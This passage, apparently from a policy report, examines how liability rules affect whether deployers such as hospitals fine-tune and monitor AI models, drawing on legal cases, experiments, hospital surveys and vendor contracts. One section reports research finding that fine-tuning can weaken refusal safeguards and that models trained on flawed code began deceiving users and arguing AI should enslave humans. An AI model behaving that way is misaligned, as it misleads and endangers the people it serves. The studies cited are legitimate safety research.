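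The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 instead exempts a service that hosts users' material from liability if it does not know that the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Under Article 7, a service does not lose this exemption merely because it voluntarily checks for illegal content, provided that it does so diligently and in good faith. Moderating would therefore not by itself have made Prodigy liable under these rules.

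But Article 7 does not protect a service whose moderator finds a defamatory message and leaves it up. The service then knows about the message and can lose the exemption for it, whereas a service that never looked could plead ignorance until somebody complained. This is a milder version of the problem Arlen describes, in which monitoring produces evidence. The service can usually avoid liability by deleting the message, while a hospital that finds a blood thinner missing from an old discharge note may be too late to prevent the stroke. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, so they cannot rely entirely on ignorance.

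There seems to be no good estimate of how much either rule increased moderation. The Prodigy ruling came from a single trial judge and lasted less than nine months before Congress passed Section 230. Section 230 applied throughout the country and Article 7 throughout the EU, so neither left an obvious comparison group. Large American platforms now moderate heavily, but advertisers and users would give them reasons to do so under most rules.

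The clearest case of withdrawal came in 2018, when the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personal ads. Days earlier, Congress had voted to remove some of Section 230's protection for websites involved in sex trafficking and to make it a crime to run a website with the intention of promoting prostitution. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of the users were presumably looking for lawful relationships, and they lost the service too. Craigslist stopped the activity instead of continuing it unchecked, much as a hospital might give up further training.

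### When stepping back pays

The cases differ in what a party had to give up to escape liability.

| Rule | What could make a party liable | How it could escape | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Factors test for lenders | Enough involvement in the borrower's finances to influence its waste | Refuse the loan or stay out of the borrower's finances | Some refused loans, but less pollution than after the 1996 law |
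| Ability-to-control test for parent companies | Power over the subsidiary | Sell the subsidiary | Less pollution than after Bestfoods |
| Actual-control test for parent companies | Running the subsidiary in practice | Let the subsidiary run itself | Less pollution than after Bestfoods |
| Stratton Oakmont rule for websites | Moderating what users post | Stop moderating | No measurement |

Under the Fleet Factors test, a lender gained nothing by ignoring a borrower's waste, because it was liable for what it could have influenced. Once it had a large say in the borrower's finances, its best protection was to make sure there was no pollution. The same was true of a parent company in a place that used the ability-to-control test. Both were liable more or less regardless of how closely they watched, and the evidence suggests that this made them watch more closely.

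Prodigy was liable because it moderated content. It could have avoided liability by switching off its moderation software and dismissing its volunteer moderators, which would also have saved money. Congress was right to worry about this, but the prediction that services would stop moderating is based on their incentive to do so rather than on measured behaviour.

The actual-control test suggests that firms don't always avoid liability when they can. A parent company can avoid it by letting a subsidiary run itself, but it then gives up control over its own investment, which may cost it more than the expected clean-up. Lenders could also avoid liability, but lending is their business. What firms give up by stepping back therefore probably matters as much as the rule that makes them liable.

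The EU's product liability directive resembles the Prodigy ruling in that a hospital can avoid a manufacturer's liability by using the model as supplied. A hospital like Aarau, where fine-tuning added little, might do so quite readily. A software firm that sells trained models has no product without the training, so it is more like the parent company and would be more likely to keep training models and improve its testing.

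A rule like Fleet Factors would instead make the hospital liable for any model whose notes it was able to check and correct, whether or not it had trained the model. The hospital would no longer avoid liability by returning to the supplied model. It could still do so by giving up language models, as some banks gave up lending to petrol stations and dry cleaners. It would be most tempted to give them up if it could not predict how much checking a court would expect.

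## Laboratory and field experiments on liability and care

Laboratory experiments avoid two weaknesses of Bellon's study of lenders, which could not rule out other regional changes or observe banks' monitoring. Experimenters assign people to liability rules at random, so the groups differ only by chance. They also record every decision about safety. But the decisions are artificial and the sums are small.

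### Paying to prevent accidents

In an early experiment, Kornhauser and Schotter (*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, 1990) asked participants how much they would spend to make an accident less likely. Some participants were strictly liable, and others were liable only if they had spent less than a set standard. In theory, both groups should spend the same amount if the standard is set at the level that is best for society.

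Participants under strict liability first spent too much on care and later too little, while those under negligence stayed closer to the best amount, according to a review of the field by the law professor McAdams (1998). Negligence also did better on a measure of efficiency, according to a summary from the National Science Foundation, which funded a follow-up.

Participants under the negligence rule knew from the standard how much to spend, while strictly liable participants had to work it out for themselves. A run of rounds without an accident may have convinced the strictly liable participants that they were overspending. A strictly liable hospital could likewise start reading fewer of its model's notes each week after a period without an accident. A negligence rule would help the hospital less than it helped the participants, though, because a hospital often learns the exact standard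 only when a court applies it.

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) included a real victim, unlike the previous experiment, in which only the person who caused the accident lost money. The 192 participants, students at the University of Jena in Germany, first had to earn their starting money by adding up numbers. The 12 slowest went home, and the other 180 each made decisions as a firm with 40 units of money, worth about €6.70. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and the firm could pay one unit to reduce the chance to 1%. The students played two sets of five rounds and learned only at the end of each set whether they had been the firm or the victim.

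Suppose the victim has 30 units. Under strict liability, paying for safety saves the firm 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 units in expected damages, slightly more than it costs. Under negligence, it saves 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units, because a firm that has paid for safety owes nothing. Without liability, it saves nothing. Purely selfish students should therefore always pay for safety under either liability rule, and never without one.

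| Rule | Predicted share of rounds in which students pay for safety | Actual share | Students who (almost) always paid | Students who (almost) never paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 37% | 8% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 43% | 10% |

Liability made students more careful, but much less so than the theory predicts, mainly because many already protected a stranger without any financial reason to. Without liability, students who rated themselves as more selfish were less likely to pay for this protection, but this difference disappeared under the liability rules. If hospital staff already check a model's notes out of concern for patients, liability may likewise have little effect on how much they check, and matter mostly where that concern is weak.

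The gap between strict liability and negligence could easily be due to chance. There were only 60 students under each rule, and given how much they varied, the true gap could have been anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of strict liability to 17 in favour of negligence. The study is therefore weak evidence that the two rules work equally well. Students also chose only between paying and not paying, which left less room for error than in Kornhauser and Schotter's experiment.

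In half of the sessions the victim had 50 units, more than the firm could ever repay. This did not clearly affect how often students paid for safety, but the theory also predicts no effect here, because the firm always had at least 35 units to lose and under strict liability safety is worth buying for any firm with more than 25. The experiment did not include a firm as poor as the start-up in the earlier example. Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2022), in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, found that firms spent too little on safety when they could not pay their share of a harm that two firms had caused together. Which liability-sharing rule worked better depended on the firms' relative solvency. A rule for dividing damages between a developer and a hospital might therefore work badly between the same developer and a start-up.

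### Giving up useful acts

Unlike the Jena students, who could make their firm safer but could not close it, participants in *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) could avoid causing harm altogether. The 196 participants, in Québec and Strasbourg, played 20 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each participant could take a harmless 6 units or choose an act that cost each of the other three 4 units, 12 in total. The harmful act earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 units at random, and only the person choosing knew the amount. The group as a whole did better from the harmful act than from the harmless one when it earned 20 or 22 units, since 20 − 12 = 8 is more than 6, and worse when it earned 14 or 16.

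Participants under strict liability had to repay the 12 units whatever the act had earned, while those under negligence had to repay them only if it had earned 14 or 16. The experimenters enforced each rule every time in some sessions and half the time in others. The table gives the share of participants who chose the harmful act.

| Rule | Act earns 14 | Act earns 16 | Act earns 20 | Act earns 22 |
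|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% | 18% | 83% | 91% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% | 94% | 97% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 42% | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54% | 75% | 99% | 99% |

Without liability, 88% of participants chose the harmful act when it earned 14 units and 97% when it earned 16. Both liability rules prevented most of these wasteful acts when the experimenters always enforced them.

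Strict liability also deterred some people from useful acts. When the act earned 20 units and enforcement was certain, 17% of strictly liable participants declined it, compared with 6% under negligence. By declining, they gave up 2 units, although everyone they harmed would have received full compensation. This is like a hospital giving up worthwhile training of an AI model because it would be liable for the results. But 2 units were worth only five euro cents in Strasbourg, and a hospital would probably think harder before giving up a model that saved its doctors hours of work.

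Liability also reduced harmful choices when expected damages were too low to make them unprofitable. With enforcement half the time, a harmful act that earned 14 units left 8 after expected damages, compared with 6 for the harmless act. Yet the share of participants who chose the harmful act fell from 88% without liability to 54% under negligence and 42% under strict liability. Deffains and colleagues estimate that participants treated each unit of uncompensated loss to others as a loss to themselves of 0.28 units without liability, 0.37 under negligence and 0.50 under strict liability. The harmful act brought participants 2 extra units and left others with an expected uncompensated loss of 6. That loss counts as 1.7 units at a weight of 0.28, which is less than the gain, but as 3 units at a weight of 0.50, which is more.

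So the law seems to have made people care more about those they might harm. When Deffains and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, both liability rules still increased this concern, but the difference between them was no longer clear. *Unpacking Negligence Liability* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2016) found separate effects from setting a standard of conduct, expressing blame and making people pay damages.

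After each round, participants in the Deffains experiment could express disapproval of one another. They disapproved of people who had caused harm, whether or not the act had benefited the group, and even if the victims had been compensated. People who met with disapproval for a harmful act were less likely to repeat it. A hospital might face the same reaction if its model harmed one patient while helping many others. That would give it another reason to avoid training one, whatever the law on damages.

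### The day-care fine

Making people pay can also weaken their sense of duty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents collected a child late. They counted late parents for four weeks. Some centres then introduced a fine of about three dollars for parents more than ten minutes late, and removed it after twelve weeks. Lateness rose significantly after the fine began and did not fall when it ended.

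*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment over 18 weeks in ten centres, six of which fined late parents. This time the researchers recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone them about the study. Lateness again increased in the six centres with fines and stayed level in the other four. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before, and lateness rose further after the fine ended.

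The best-known explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teacher, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Removing the fine did not restore the lost sense of duty. Gneezy and Rustichini also stress that the contract with parents was incomplete because it did not mention lateness. Some parents may have feared a worse penalty, such as losing their child's place, until they learned from the fine how little they risked. If so, a larger fine might have reduced lateness, whereas on the first explanation even a large fine would have to make up for the lost sense of duty.

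A French town had the opposite experience. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that Asnières-sur-Seine began to charge late parents at its 32 municipal after-school centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of 40%. Deschamps and Pénin point to three differences from Haifa:

- the town consulted parents before it introduced the charge;
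- it explained the charge by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and did not emphasise the cost;
- the charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

Since all three applied at once, it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. The town also had no comparison centres without the charge, so part of the fall could have had other causes.

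In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey. In the initial results, respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and the fine did not make them see lateness as less of a moral matter. This is a weaker test than the original because, as McAdams notes, what people say they would do often differs from what they do. The Haifa parents were also paying for lateness with their own money.

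The Haifa result therefore does not establish that payments generally weaken a sense of duty. Liability had the opposite effect in the Deffains experiment, possibly because participants had to compensate for the exact loss they had caused, whereas the Haifa fine was the same for any delay over ten minutes. A small fixed charge for each faulty discharge note would be more like the Haifa fine. A hospital that had checked notes out of duty might then decide that paying the charge was cheaper than checking. Damages for a patient's stroke would be less likely to have this effect, because they are large and depend on the harm.

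### What carries over to organisations

Random assignment makes experiments good at testing whether a rule changes behaviour and in which direction. McAdams cautions that the results may not apply elsewhere, partly because most participants are students and know they are being observed. According to Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, how closely an experiment must resemble the real situation depends on how people make decisions. An abstract game is enough only if people reason the same way in every setting. The instructions in Jena used the word "event" instead of "accident" and did not describe anyone as a victim. Doctors might react quite differently to a patient's stroke than participants did to this neutral wording.

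The experiments are a poor guide to the size of any effect in a hospital. In Jena, buying safety under strict liability improved a student's expected earnings by three to ten cents a round, while a single stroke could cost a hospital €100,000 or more. Students also knew the exact chance of an accident, whereas a hospital does not. The students had no insurer to pay damages or demand better testing.

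The students in these experiments also had no lawyers to point out that using a model as supplied avoids liability for modifying it, and they might not have noticed this themselves. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate how many organisations would stop training models. However, a manager who has already promised a hospital's doctors a better model may be harder to discourage than a student with five cents at stake.

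None of these experiments involved an AI system, so none varied who had trained it.

### An experiment on training and monitoring

A direct test would assign participants the role of deployer and vary the rule that transfers liability to them. In each round, the deployer would choose whether to train the model and whether to monitor it, or choose not to use it and earn nothing. A second participant would play the developer and a third the patient, who would lose 10 points if the model caused harm. The developer would compensate the patient whenever the deployer was not liable. The following payoffs keep the proportions of the earlier hospital example and add the option of monitoring an untrained model.

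| Deployer's choice | Points earned, after the cost of monitoring | Chance of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as supplied | 5.5 | 30% | 3.0 |
| As supplied, monitored | 4.5 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Trained | 7.5 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Trained and monitored | 6.5 | 15% | 1.5 |

The experimenters would assign each participant to one of four rules, under which the deployer is never liable, always liable, liable only after training the model, or liable only after training it without monitoring. As in the earlier example, deployers who maximise their own payoff would train and monitor the model if they were always liable or liable only after training without monitoring, but would use it as supplied if they were liable only after training it.

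The experimenters should also vary how much training is worth. If training added 3 points instead of 2, a deployer who cared only about the payoff would train and monitor even under the third rule. Participants who still refused would be avoiding liability for reasons other than money, such as fear of blame. If participants trained even when it added only 2 points, the warnings about withdrawal would look exaggerated, at least for small stakes.

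In some sessions, harm from an unmonitored model would be discovered only a quarter of the time, while monitoring would always reveal it. This would test whether strictly liable deployers avoid monitoring, as Arlen's argument predicts. In other sessions, participants would not know in advance how much training counts as a substantial modification, and a judge would decide after the harm had occurred. Comparing these with sessions that had a clear threshold would show whether uncertainty about the threshold discourages training.

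A second version could replace the yes-or-no choice about monitoring with real work. Participants would choose examples to train a small model that summarises letters, then decide how many summaries to read before a deadline. The experimenters could count the errors participants caught. They could also recruit hospital managers and software buyers as well as students, and offer some participants insurance or a short consultation with a lawyer.

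Such an experiment would need about 170 people under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of participants who train. That is nearly three times as many as Angelova and colleagues had in Jena.

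## What further training changes in a model, and how deployers respond

In the hospital example, further training raised the yearly chance of harm from 3% to 4% unless the hospital also monitored the model, but those figures were only illustrative. Real training can make a model more or less dangerous, even when the training is brief.

### Side effects of a short course of training

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that customers could weaken this safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models refuse less reliably, though the effect was smaller than with harmful material. The study used Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would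 weaken a current model's safeguards.

The finding still affects what a court could expect of a modifier. Before 2023, a firm that fine-tuned a public chatbot on its own customer letters might have argued that nobody could foresee any effect on the chatbot's refusals. It would struggle to argue that now if it never retested the refusals after training. This fault poses less risk to our hospital, since its doctors have no reason to ask a discharge-note program about weapons.

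Well-meaning modifiers can also add risk when their changes work as intended. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a modifier may improve a model's ability at a legitimate task, and that the same ability may then help somebody do harm. For example, a model that a firm trains to find weaknesses in its own software can also find them in other people's software.

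In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a few thousand examples in which an assistant gave a user computer code with security flaws the user did not know about. Afterwards the models sometimes gave dangerous advice, deceived people, or argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, behaved this way in about a fifth of its answers to selected questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. The effect did not appear when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the flawed code, such as a class on computer security.

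Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later saw similar behaviour in much smaller models after training them on bad medical advice. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that further training on only a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a model's behaviour.

These experiments mostly used deliberately incorrect data. A hospital's old discharge notes contain scattered mistakes, which may or may not have a similar effect. If they did, a hospital that tested its model only on discharge notes would probably not notice. Because the fault is easy to repair once someone has found it, the case for testing broadly is stronger than the case for giving up training.

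### Errors that local training can remove

A model may be unsafe to use as supplied. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is the leading American supplier of electronic health records. In tests by outside researchers, the program scored 0.63 on a measure called AUROC, far below what Epic had advertised.

AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. Epic's program scored about 0.63, which means it ranked about 63 of every 100 such pairs correctly. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, most failures of this kind in healthcare happen because the patients in the original tests differ from those the model is later used on.

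Training on local patients is one remedy. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, studied models for detecting Covid-19 at four English hospital trusts. They compared three ways of using a finished model at a new hospital: leaving it unchanged, adjusting the score at which it flagged a patient, and fine-tuning it on the new hospital's patients. Fine-tuning worked best, with average AUROCs between 0.870 and 0.925. These were small diagnostic models, not language models, but the physicians at Aarau also found fewer invented statements after fine-tuning.

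Neither study counted injured patients, and a doctor may catch a model's mistake before it does any harm. Still, it is plausible that some further training reduces risk, which makes a rule that applies only to modifiers look worse. Suppose that training our hospital's model lowered the chance of harm from 3% to 2.5%, even without monitoring, and still made the model worth 2,000 more. A hospital that was strictly liable only if it trained would keep

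7,500 − 2,500 = 5,000

with training and 5,500 without it. It would therefore use the model as supplied, although the trained one was both safer for patients and more useful to doctors. A smaller risk for which the hospital must pay can cost it more than a larger one for which it need not.

### How many hospitals test their models

The clearest evidence on whether deployers look for such faults comes from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their software. Most of its questions on testing concern predictive AI, which calculates scores such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 answers from more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of the hospitals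 with such models had tested them for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested whether the models were biased, meaning that they worked less well for some groups of patients than others.

ONC, the federal office for health information technology, used the same survey to distinguish hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only a few.

| Hospitals with predictive AI that | 2023 | 2024 |
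|---|---|---|
| tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| monitored at least some models after launch | not asked | 79% |
| monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |

Nong's figures are close to ONC's for hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2023. The share of hospitals that tested any models hardly changed, but hospitals seem to have tested more of their models. The difference between Nong's 61% and ONC's 82% therefore does not mean that many more hospitals had started testing.

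The share of hospitals testing all or most models rose by 13 percentage points for bias and 8 for accuracy. In 2024 the federal government also adopted the rule against discriminatory clinical algorithms that Luan and colleagues modelled. Some hospitals may have been testing more to prepare for it, which would be weak evidence that legal duties make deployers supervise better. But ONC's figures do not include hospitals' reasons, and professional guidance on AI was spreading at the same time.

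*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined how often hospitals combine accuracy testing, bias testing and monitoring after launch. In a slightly different sample from the 2024 survey, 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three for most or all of their models. Another 33% did none of them that widely. Hospitals therefore tend to have either a system for checking their models or very little checking at all.

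The hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and one that ran a single quick comparison can give the same answer as one that audits its models every month. The person answering was typically the chief information officer, yet 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch, and 21% did not know whether it tested them for bias. About half the hospitals responded. ONC weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals that take little interest in their software may be less likely to respond.

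ONC found that 74% of hospitals held several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Damages fall on the hospital as a whole, so a committee that does not pay them may react less to any liability rule than the single decision-maker in Shavell's model.

### Hospitals that build and hospitals that buy

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that developed their own models tested them locally more often than hospitals that relied on their records supplier. They thought this was probably because building and testing models take similar skills. If so, a rule that discouraged hospitals from building models could also reduce monitoring, because a hospital that dissolved its model-building team would lose the people best able to check the models it bought instead.

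Money could produce the same pattern, however. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, describes the hospitals that built and tested their own models as better funded. Wealthier hospitals can afford to build models, and they can also afford to test whatever they use. Suppose there are 100 hospitals, half of them well funded, and that building has no effect on testing at all:

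| | Number of hospitals | Share that build models | Share that test models, whether they build or buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 50 | 80% | 80% |
| Poorly funded | 50 | 30% | 40% |

Of the 55 hospitals that build models, 40 are well funded and 15 are not, so the number that test is

0.8 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 38, or 69%.

Of the 45 that only buy, the number that test is

0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 = 22, or 49%.

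Builders would then test 20 percentage points more often than buyers, even though no hospital had changed its testing because it built a model.

Hospitals differ greatly in resources. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that hospitals in a larger group were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics. Hospitals with high profit margins were also more likely to do so. A commercial survey of 182 hospital leaders, which Advisory Board (2025) summarises, found that large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety in 2026, while small hospitals planned to spend 2.3% of a much smaller budget. If the budgets were $10 million and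 $1 million, the large system would spend $680,000 and the small hospital $23,000, which might not pay for even a part-time specialist.

In the same survey, 80% of the leaders said it was hard to verify suppliers' claims about AI without formal governance. Small hospitals therefore depend most on these claims, even though they have the least ability to check them. Liability would give them more reason to test, but a rural hospital without a data scientist would still lack the expertise to do so.

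*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, likewise found that most hospitals lack the staff and systems to supervise AI continuously. It also noted that the studies it covered do not establish that this shortage causes the other problems. Researchers could test this convincingly by following hospitals before and after they start building models, or by comparing hospitals that build models with hospitals that buy them and have similar budgets and staff.

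Hospitals that say they developed their own AI have also not necessarily changed a model's weights. In 2025, 51% of surveyed hospitals that used any AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means modifying commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them, which customises a model without changing its weights. For generative AI, which writes text, the share was 29%, so hospitals like Aarau, which train a language model on their own records, are probably rare.

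In 2025, 34% of American hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, and 67% of these relied only on tools from the supplier of their electronic records. Most had therefore already chosen something close to the model as supplied, even though the EU directive does not apply to them. Convenience, cost and lack of staff seem enough to deter deployers from further training. A transfer of liability would change little for many of these hospitals, which had never trained a model further, but it might stop some of the others from starting.

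The survey also gives no sign that hospitals have to choose between checking AI and using it, which may somewhat reassure anyone who fears that careful hospitals will hold back. Everson and colleagues compared the use of generative AI in 2024 among hospitals with predictive models. Of those that did all three kinds of checks for most of their models, 40% already used generative AI in their record systems and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did none of the checks for most of their models, 28% used it and 19% planned to within a year. Hospitals that checked more were more likely to use it or plan to, though they seem to have been in less of a hurry. Money and skilled staff may again explain both the checking and the adoption.

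### What developers' contracts cover

If developers thought that further training made their models much riskier, they might withdraw contractual protection from customers who did it. Large developers often promise to indemnify business customers, which means defending them against certain lawsuits and paying the resulting damages. The indemnities they advertise cover intellectual property claims. They would protect a hospital if a publisher claimed that the model had copied its textbook, but not if a patient sued over a stroke.

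OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, do not list fine-tuning among the reasons for losing this protection. Customers do lose it if they "did not have the right to use the Input or fine-tuning files" that produced the disputed text. They also lose it if they switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters and safety features, or should have known that the output infringed someone's rights. These terms are closer to a duty of care than to liability triggered by involvement, because they penalise customers for using data without the right to do so or neglecting safeguards, rather than for training itself.

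Under another, much broader exclusion, OpenAI does not indemnify a customer for output that the customer modified or used in combination with products from elsewhere. Read literally, this could apply to a hospital whose doctor corrects a note, or whose own software inserts the note into a patient's record. Doctors ought to correct notes, so a hospital could lose its protection through careful supervision. A court might read the clause more narrowly, for instance as applying only when the modification caused the infringement.

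OpenAI's terms can place more responsibility on someone who writes instructions for ChatGPT than on someone who changes a model's weights. Anyone can build a "GPT", a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and documents. As between the builder and OpenAI, the builder is solely responsible for those instructions and for any output based on them. The EU directive is likely to divide responsibility differently.

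For the stroke patient, the more important part of the terms is OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. If a hospital trained an OpenAI model to recommend treatments, this statement would make it harder for the hospital to avoid a manufacturer's liability under the EU directive by arguing that OpenAI had foreseen the new purpose. The hospital could reply that OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but in the terms for that product, OpenAI tells users to verify the product's information and not to rely mainly on it for decisions about patients.

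Microsoft gives customers a reason to monitor their applications. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what Azure OpenAI Service customers have had to do since December 2023 to be sure of Microsoft's help against copyright claims. They must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test whether their application reproduces other people's material, and deal with any significant copying they find. They must also keep the test report and give it to Microsoft if somebody makes a claim.

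This reverses the incentive Arlen described, under which a firm may prefer not to look for faults. A Microsoft customer that doesn't look has no report, so it loses the right to have Microsoft defend it. The same arrangement could work for injuries if a developer promised to share the damages with hospitals that kept proper test records. But Microsoft's conditions cover only copyright, and a developer might hesitate to make such a promise for strokes, which are more expensive and harder to prevent with a filter.

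According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, a customer can also lose copyright protection by connecting an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants. Microsoft's protection covers that model's output only if the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the conditions there. A hospital that connected a model it had downloaded and trained on its own server would therefore be unprotected. Microsoft excludes such models because it does not control them, and the EU directive gives much the same reason for making modifiers liable.

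Google Cloud announced two indemnities in 2023, one for the data Google uses to train its models and one for what the models generate. The first covers Google's own use of training data, so it offers little to a hospital worried about records it added itself. In April 2026, Google Cloud's list of indemnified services included the "generally available versions" of models such as Gemini. A customer that had tuned Gemini on its own data would be wise to ask whether the tuned model still counted as a generally available version.

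None of this shows how customers respond. A hospital's lawyer might welcome OpenAI's terms because they don't interfere with fine-tuning. But OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, so the clause on fine-tuning files will matter to fewer customers over time.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns, this gives the manufacturer a reason to leave a mediocre model alone, because every improvement may need another application.

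Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their original application. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan may also allow different versions at different hospitals, each adapted to local patients.

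Suppose a company sells a program that warns of sepsis. Its plan could state that it will retrain the program on each hospital's records once a year, that every new version must detect at least as many cases as the old one on a fixed set of test patients, and that it will withdraw any version that doesn't. Each hospital would get a version that fits its patients, and the company would have to prove that each version had passed the test.

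Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider planned for in its initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. In both systems, the advance approval belongs to the manufacturer or provider, so a hospital that retrains the sepsis program itself, outside the plan, gets no protection from it. This encourages manufacturers and providers to do further training themselves, and gives hospitals a reason to ask them to.

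Advance approval also settles only the regulatory question. If a retrained version misses a case of sepsis, the patient can still sue, and the company cannot count on the FDA's approval to defeat the claim. But the company would have dated test results for each version, which is the kind of evidence it would need to show it had taken care.

### What firms say about the EU rules, and what they have done

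In spring 2025 the Commission's AI Office sought comments on its planned guidelines for general-purpose models. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* proposed a rule for models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. If a modifier's training pushed the total above that threshold, the modifier would have had to assess the systemic risks of the whole model, not only of its own changes.

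*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry reply in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that this could create perverse incentives, such as firms "avoiding minor safety modifications to stay below the GPAISR threshold" (GPAISR means general-purpose AI models with systemic risk). A firm might leave a known fault in a model because the training needed to correct it would make the firm responsible for everything else.

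That is the withdrawal prediction in its most worrying form, but the situation would rarely have arisen with small amounts of training. Fine-tuning our 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. As a share of the threshold, that is

(4.2 × 10¹⁸) / 10²⁵ ≈ 0.00004%.

The hospital's training would have pushed a model over the threshold only if the developer had stopped training just below it. The objection is stronger for firms that train on hundreds of billions of tokens. But it is also a prediction by an interested party that wanted looser rules in general, and it came with no example of a firm that had left out a safety improvement.

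Another weakness of the AI Office's proposal was that it applied only if the modifier knew, or could reasonably have known, how much compute the developer had used. Developers often keep this secret, and according to the industry reply, they would have to disclose it to authorities but not to their customers. A modifier close to the threshold would then have had a reason not to ask. This resembles the hospital that prefers not to read its model's notes, although the modifier would be avoiding information about the model's origin rather than its faults.

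The same reply also objected to a requirement that would have made developers update a public summary of their training data for every new version of a model. It warned that doing this after each minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements. It also argued that companies that host models and those that develop them should be free to agree by contract which of them counts as the provider. Firms that expect to bargain over responsibility presumably plan to stay in the business, but the party with less bargaining power could end up with duties it is badly placed to carry out.

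Williams and colleagues, independent researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, also expect side effects. They think regulating modifiers directly could stifle innovation, especially at smaller firms. They think holding the original developer responsible for what modifiers do could have a similar effect, because the developer may then forbid even harmless modifications. The hospital could therefore lose the chance to train a model even if it bore no liability itself. This argument, too, is based on incentives rather than on what developers have done.

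Few reactions to the European rules have been observed because the rules have had little chance to affect anyone. Hardly any modifications reach the compute threshold, and by early December 2026 neither the AI Act's duties for those who modify high-risk systems nor the new product liability directive had begun to apply. A hospital may already have dropped a project because its lawyers were worried about the directive, but no court has yet applied it to a fine-tuned model, and no hospital has yet worked under it.

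The American surveys record what hospitals report doing, but they do not compare hospitals that become liable by training a model with hospitals that don't, so they cannot isolate the effect of transferring liability. The share of American hospitals with generative AI in their record systems rose from about 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and growth that fast could easily hide such an effect. Suppose that the share in a European country would have risen from 30% to 60% without a new rule, but rose only to 52% with it. The rule would have kept 8% of hospitals from using AI, yet anyone who looked only at that country would see use rise by 22 percentage points and might conclude that the rule had done no harm.

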